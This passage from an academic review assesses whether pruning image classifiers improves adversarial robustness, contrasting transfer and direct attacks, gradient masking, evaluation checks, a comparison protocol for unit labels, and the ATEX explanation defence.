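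Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four networks and concluded that robustness stayed about the same. They created every altered image using a dense network, so they did not test what an attacker could do with access to the pruned one. Some of their attacks were also too strong to reveal a difference. Projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, almost ten times the usual 8/255. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy, this attack left a dense ResNet50 with 7.8% and its pruned versions with 7.1% to 8.3% under one pruning criterion.

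One result varied sharply with the amount of pruning. Removing 10% of MobileNet's filters using another criterion raised its accuracy under the same attack from 7.4% to 18.3%, but removing 20% reduced it to 4.6%.

*On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, by Jordao and Pedrini, reports attacks in both directions, so readers can separate the effect of pruning from that of transfer. The table shows accuracy under a single-step attack on ResNet56.

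| Network used to build the images | Accuracy of the dense network | Accuracy of the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 21.6% | 32.7% |
| Pruned | 33.9% | 25.3% |

When the images are built on the dense network, pruning appears to add 11 percentage points. When each network is tested on images built on it, the gain is 3.7 points. The dense network also does much better on images built on the pruned one, so most of the 11 points come from testing a network on images built on a different one.

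The remaining 3.7 points may not come from pruning either. Jordao and Pedrini also trained the smaller architecture from scratch, which gave gains of 3.6 points with one training schedule and 1.6 with another.

### Why a transfer attack can overstate protection

A transfer attack moves each pixel in the direction that works on the first network, which may not be the best direction on the second. In a made-up example, a unit's response is a weighted sum of five pixels, with weights 2, −1, 1, −2 and 0.1. Pruning deletes the last weight, and retraining changes the others to 2, 1, −1 and −2. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can raise the unpruned unit's response by 0.61. The same altered image raises the pruned unit's response by only 0.2, because two pixels now move in the wrong direction. An attacker who uses the pruned unit's own weights can raise its response by 0.6, so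 pruning gives almost no protection.

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, tested a pruning method that deletes the weights with the largest positive loss gradients on attacked images. They used four architectures at five levels of compression, up to 32 times (about 97% sparsity), with three trials each. The pruned networks classified adversarial images built using the dense network almost as well as clean ones, but the researchers judged that no pruning method protected against direct attacks well enough to count as a defence. The result for transferred images may be too favourable, because the researchers used attacked training images both to choose which weights to delete and to test the networks.

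In tests of ordinary pruning methods, accuracy on transferred images almost always rose and then fell as compression increased, while accuracy under direct attack followed no consistent pattern. A study that used only transfer attacks could therefore report an ideal level of sparsity that offers no protection against an adaptive attacker.

In language models, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) similarly reports that attacks built on a moderately pruned model sometimes transfer better than attacks built on the full model, but that heavy pruning weakens transfer substantially.

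A transfer attack is still the right test when the attacker is an outsider who has only the public dense network. But the developer in the auditing example has the pruned network and can attack it directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except easily replaced secrets, such as an encryption key.

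### Gradient masking

An attack built on the pruned network can still fail even though the network is vulnerable. Most attacks follow a gradient, and some defences make that gradient useless without removing the altered images that would fool the network, which is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

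They describe three ways a defence can mask gradients:

- It may contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run the real step forwards and use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- It may behave randomly, so that a gradient from one run is misleading. The attacker can average over many runs.
- It may involve so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid them.

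One of the broken defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some activations to zero each time the network runs, with a probability that depends on their size. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at every step of their attack and fixed a numerical fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. Ordinary pruning is not random, so this result does not show that it masks gradients.

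Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in ordinary classifiers for voting data, because the networks' probabilities were often so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded them. Heavy pruning could have a similar effect. Khalid and colleagues found that almost all the gradients they measured in one network were near zero after magnitude pruning without retraining. These were gradients of the class score with respect to a late layer, so an attack on the prediction or on a gradient heatmap might fail to make progress. An attack on a unit's label doesn't use the class score, so it might still work.

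Label attacks can also get stuck at the step that replaces negative sums with zero. If a unit's sum is −0.3 wherever an image shows a bed, raising it to −0.1 leaves the output at zero, so the search registers no progress. A pruned unit that outputs zero on more images would cause this more often and appear harder to manipulate. An attacker could avoid the problem by tracking the sum instead of the output until the sum becomes positive. This argument follows from how the units work, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on pruned networks.

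Attacks on gradient heatmaps need a smooth approximation of ReLU, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used softplus for this reason. A pruning study that didn't smooth ReLU could wrongly find every network robust, whether pruned or not.

### Checks for attacks on explanations

Most published checks concern attacks on predictions, but researchers can adapt them to labels and heatmaps. The table includes checks from Athalye et al. and Carlini et al., and one from *Keep It Real* (2025). *Keep It Real* replaced a defence's gradient with random noise and found that the attack worked about as well as before.

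| Check | How to apply it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Double the number of steps until success stops rising | Success is still rising |
| Restarts | Begin from about ten random points within ε, and try several target concepts | Each start changes different labels |
| Gradient-free search | Change pixels by trial and error, using only the resulting label or heatmap | It succeeds where the gradient attack failed |
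| Random directions | Replace the gradient with noise | Success hardly falls |
| Larger ε | Raise ε until pixels can take any value | Success falls, or levels off well below 100% |
| Known weak network | Attack an unpruned network with a published success rate | Success is far below the published rate |

According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks at ε = 8/255 generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps to converge. Zhao and colleagues used at most 12 steps, and Jordao and Pedrini's attack takes only one. A gradient-free attack may need more than 100,000 queries. At 100,000 queries per image, attacking the 2,532 images altered for unit 191 would take about 250 million runs of the network, so researchers would probably have to limit gradient-free attacks to a few units or images.

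The larger-ε check works because an attacker with no limit can replace the image. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a defence whose designers reported attack success below 30% even when each pixel could change by twice its full range. They should have recognised from this result that their attack was faulty. A better attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

For a label attack with no limit on ε, the attacker could paste buses over the beds in some probe images and turn the original buses grey. A unit that detects buses should then get the label "bed", if the attacker may alter enough images. If a label never changes, the attack may be faulty or the unit may be dead. For a heatmap, the attacker could move the dog to the other side of the photograph, which should move the heatmap without changing the predicted class.

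A comparison should combine the results of different attacks unit by unit. If one attack changes 60 labels out of 100, another changes 50, and the two have 30 in common, an attacker who can use both can change 80.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a network is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They argue that such attacks can't be automated because each defence needs its own. Later work has partly automated them. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, finding 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents broke 13% to 21% of real defences, and current models would probably do better. But *Auto-ART*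 (2026), a review of robustness testing, concludes that there is still no single procedure for handling gradient masking in every setting.

### A protocol for comparing labels

A comparison for Network Dissection labels could work as follows.

1. Train at least three dense networks from different random starting points. Prune each at several sparsities, by weights and by filters separately, and retrain the results.
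2. Prepare three controls for each pruned network: a randomly pruned network with the same sparsity and retraining, a small dense network of similar size trained from scratch, and the original network with the same amount of extra training.
3. Label every network afresh with the clean probe set. Resample the images and repeat, to find out how often labels change without an attack.
4. Build a separate attack for each network, with the same ε and the same share of altered images. Give every network the same number of steps, chosen so that doubling it would not raise success on any of them.
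5. Compare networks with nearly equal clean accuracy. If pruning has lowered accuracy, use an earlier checkpoint of the dense network that matches it.
6. Report the number of labelled units, the number tested and the number changed next to every percentage, with separate figures for objects and colours.

The random-pruning control shows whether it matters which weights a developer removes, the small dense network shows whether a network of that size would do equally well without pruning, and the extra-training control shows whether retraining alone explains the result. Vora and colleagues' study shows why the extra-training control is needed. They trained the dense networks for only ten epochs and fine-tuned the pruned ones further, and MobileNet's clean accuracy rose from 79.2% to as much as 84.4% after pruning.

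Random pruning is a useful control only after retraining. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, removing 20% of a ResNet-50's weights at random, without fine-tuning, cut its accuracy on one image collection from 84.4% to 20.0%. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity left it at 84.2%. To save time, researchers could prune in one step instead of in repeated rounds, since Piras and colleagues report that several studies found little difference between the two.

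A comparison must also test enough units to distinguish a real difference from chance. If the true success rate is 80% in both networks and researchers test 51 randomly chosen units in each, chance alone could produce a gap of 15 percentage points. With 400 units in each, it could produce a gap of about 6 points. These estimates treat units as independent, but units in the same network share earlier layers, so testing several separately trained networks gives stronger evidence than testing more units from one.

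Testing at a single ε can also hide a difference between networks, as it did in Vora and colleagues' benchmark. Piras and colleagues recommend attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each input, because one run then gives success rates at every ε. Researchers could similarly record the smallest ε at which each unit's label changes. If the median rose from 3/255 to 5/255 after pruning, that would show a difference that a success rate at 8/255 could miss, because almost every label might change in both networks at that ε.

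### Four invented networks

The table applies part of the protocol to an invented dense network and three pruned versions with nearly the same accuracy. Researchers test every labelled unit. The "standard attack" uses the gradient of the network under attack. The last column counts every label changed by at least one attack, including the transfer attack and the attacks in the checks above.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Labelled units | Changed by images built on the dense network | Changed by the standard attack | Changed by any attack |
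|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.0% | 400 | 320 (80%) | 320 (80%) | 328 (82%) |
| Pruned A | 75.8% | 380 | 190 (50%) | 304 (80%) | 312 (82%) |
| Pruned B | 76.1% | 390 | 273 (70%) | 195 (50%) | 320 (82%) |
| Pruned C | 75.9% | 390 | 156 (40%) | 226 (58%) | 234 (60%) |

Network A looks robust only against images built on the dense network. Network B resists the standard attack, but images built on the dense network change more of its labels than images built on B itself. An attacker who can use B's gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so the gap is a sign of gradient masking. The other attacks change 82% of B's labels, the same share as for the dense network.

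Only C's gain survives all the attacks. The controls help determine whether pruning caused it. If the small dense network also had a rate of about 60%, C's smaller size would be enough to explain the gain. If the dense network with extra training had a rate near 60%, that would suggest the retraining caused it instead. There would be strong evidence that pruning itself caused the gain if both controls stayed near 82%, C's object labels were as hard to change as its labels overall, and the result held for other random starting points.

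### What pruning has to beat

Even a real gain would have to compete with defences that researchers designed for the purpose. Tang and colleagues' method, ATEX, fine-tunes a network so that its heatmaps are harder to manipulate. It starts from the original network f and trains a new version g to minimise

L(g(x), f(x)) + α Σ L(g(xᵖ), f(xⁱ)),

where L measures the difference between two predictions. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. For the second, the method moves the image x a short way along the direction of its heatmap to get xⁱ, then moves it at right angles to that direction to get xᵖ. The new network has to give xᵖ the same score that the original gave xⁱ.

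Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.5, and only the first matters. The method might move the image to (0.55, 0.5) and then sideways to (0.55, 0.45). If the score doesn't change during the sideways move, the gradient must still point along the first pixel, so the heatmap stays the same. Keeping the score constant during that move straightens the surface of equal scores whose bending makes manipulation possible, and the training doesn't require computing a second derivative.

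The table compares ATEX with a network that uses only softplus. Higher values mean the heatmap changed less under attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images and attack | ε | Rank correlation, ATEX | Rank correlation, softplus only | Top-k overlap, ATEX | Top-k overlap, softplus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, untargeted | 0.02 | 0.766 | 0.708 | 0.747 | 0.674 |
| Clothing, untargeted | 0.08 | 0.686 | 0.536 | 0.702 | 0.484 |
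| Digits, targeted | 0.02 | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.699 | 0.732 |
| Digits, targeted | 0.08 | 0.785 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 0.678 |

ATEX did better in every comparison Tang and colleagues report except the overlap for digits at ε = 0.02. On clothing, accuracy fell from 88.4% with the settings for ε = 0.02 to 87.0% with those for ε = 0.08. The overlap for digits was higher under the stronger attack. This would normally be a warning sign, but the method's settings also changed with ε, so the two rows describe different networks. The experiments used only small greyscale images and four-layer networks, so the gains might not carry over to a large classifier.

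For unit labels, pruning would have to beat adversarial training, which weakened the probe-image attack but did not stop it. For heatmap backdoors, pruning should be compared with Kadir and colleagues' change to batch normalization, which needs no retraining.

Many developers already prune their networks, so even modest protection from pruning would take no extra work. They could combine pruning with another defence, but they would need to test the combination separately. Heavy pruning often lowers the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, so it might undo some of the protection that training gives to labels.
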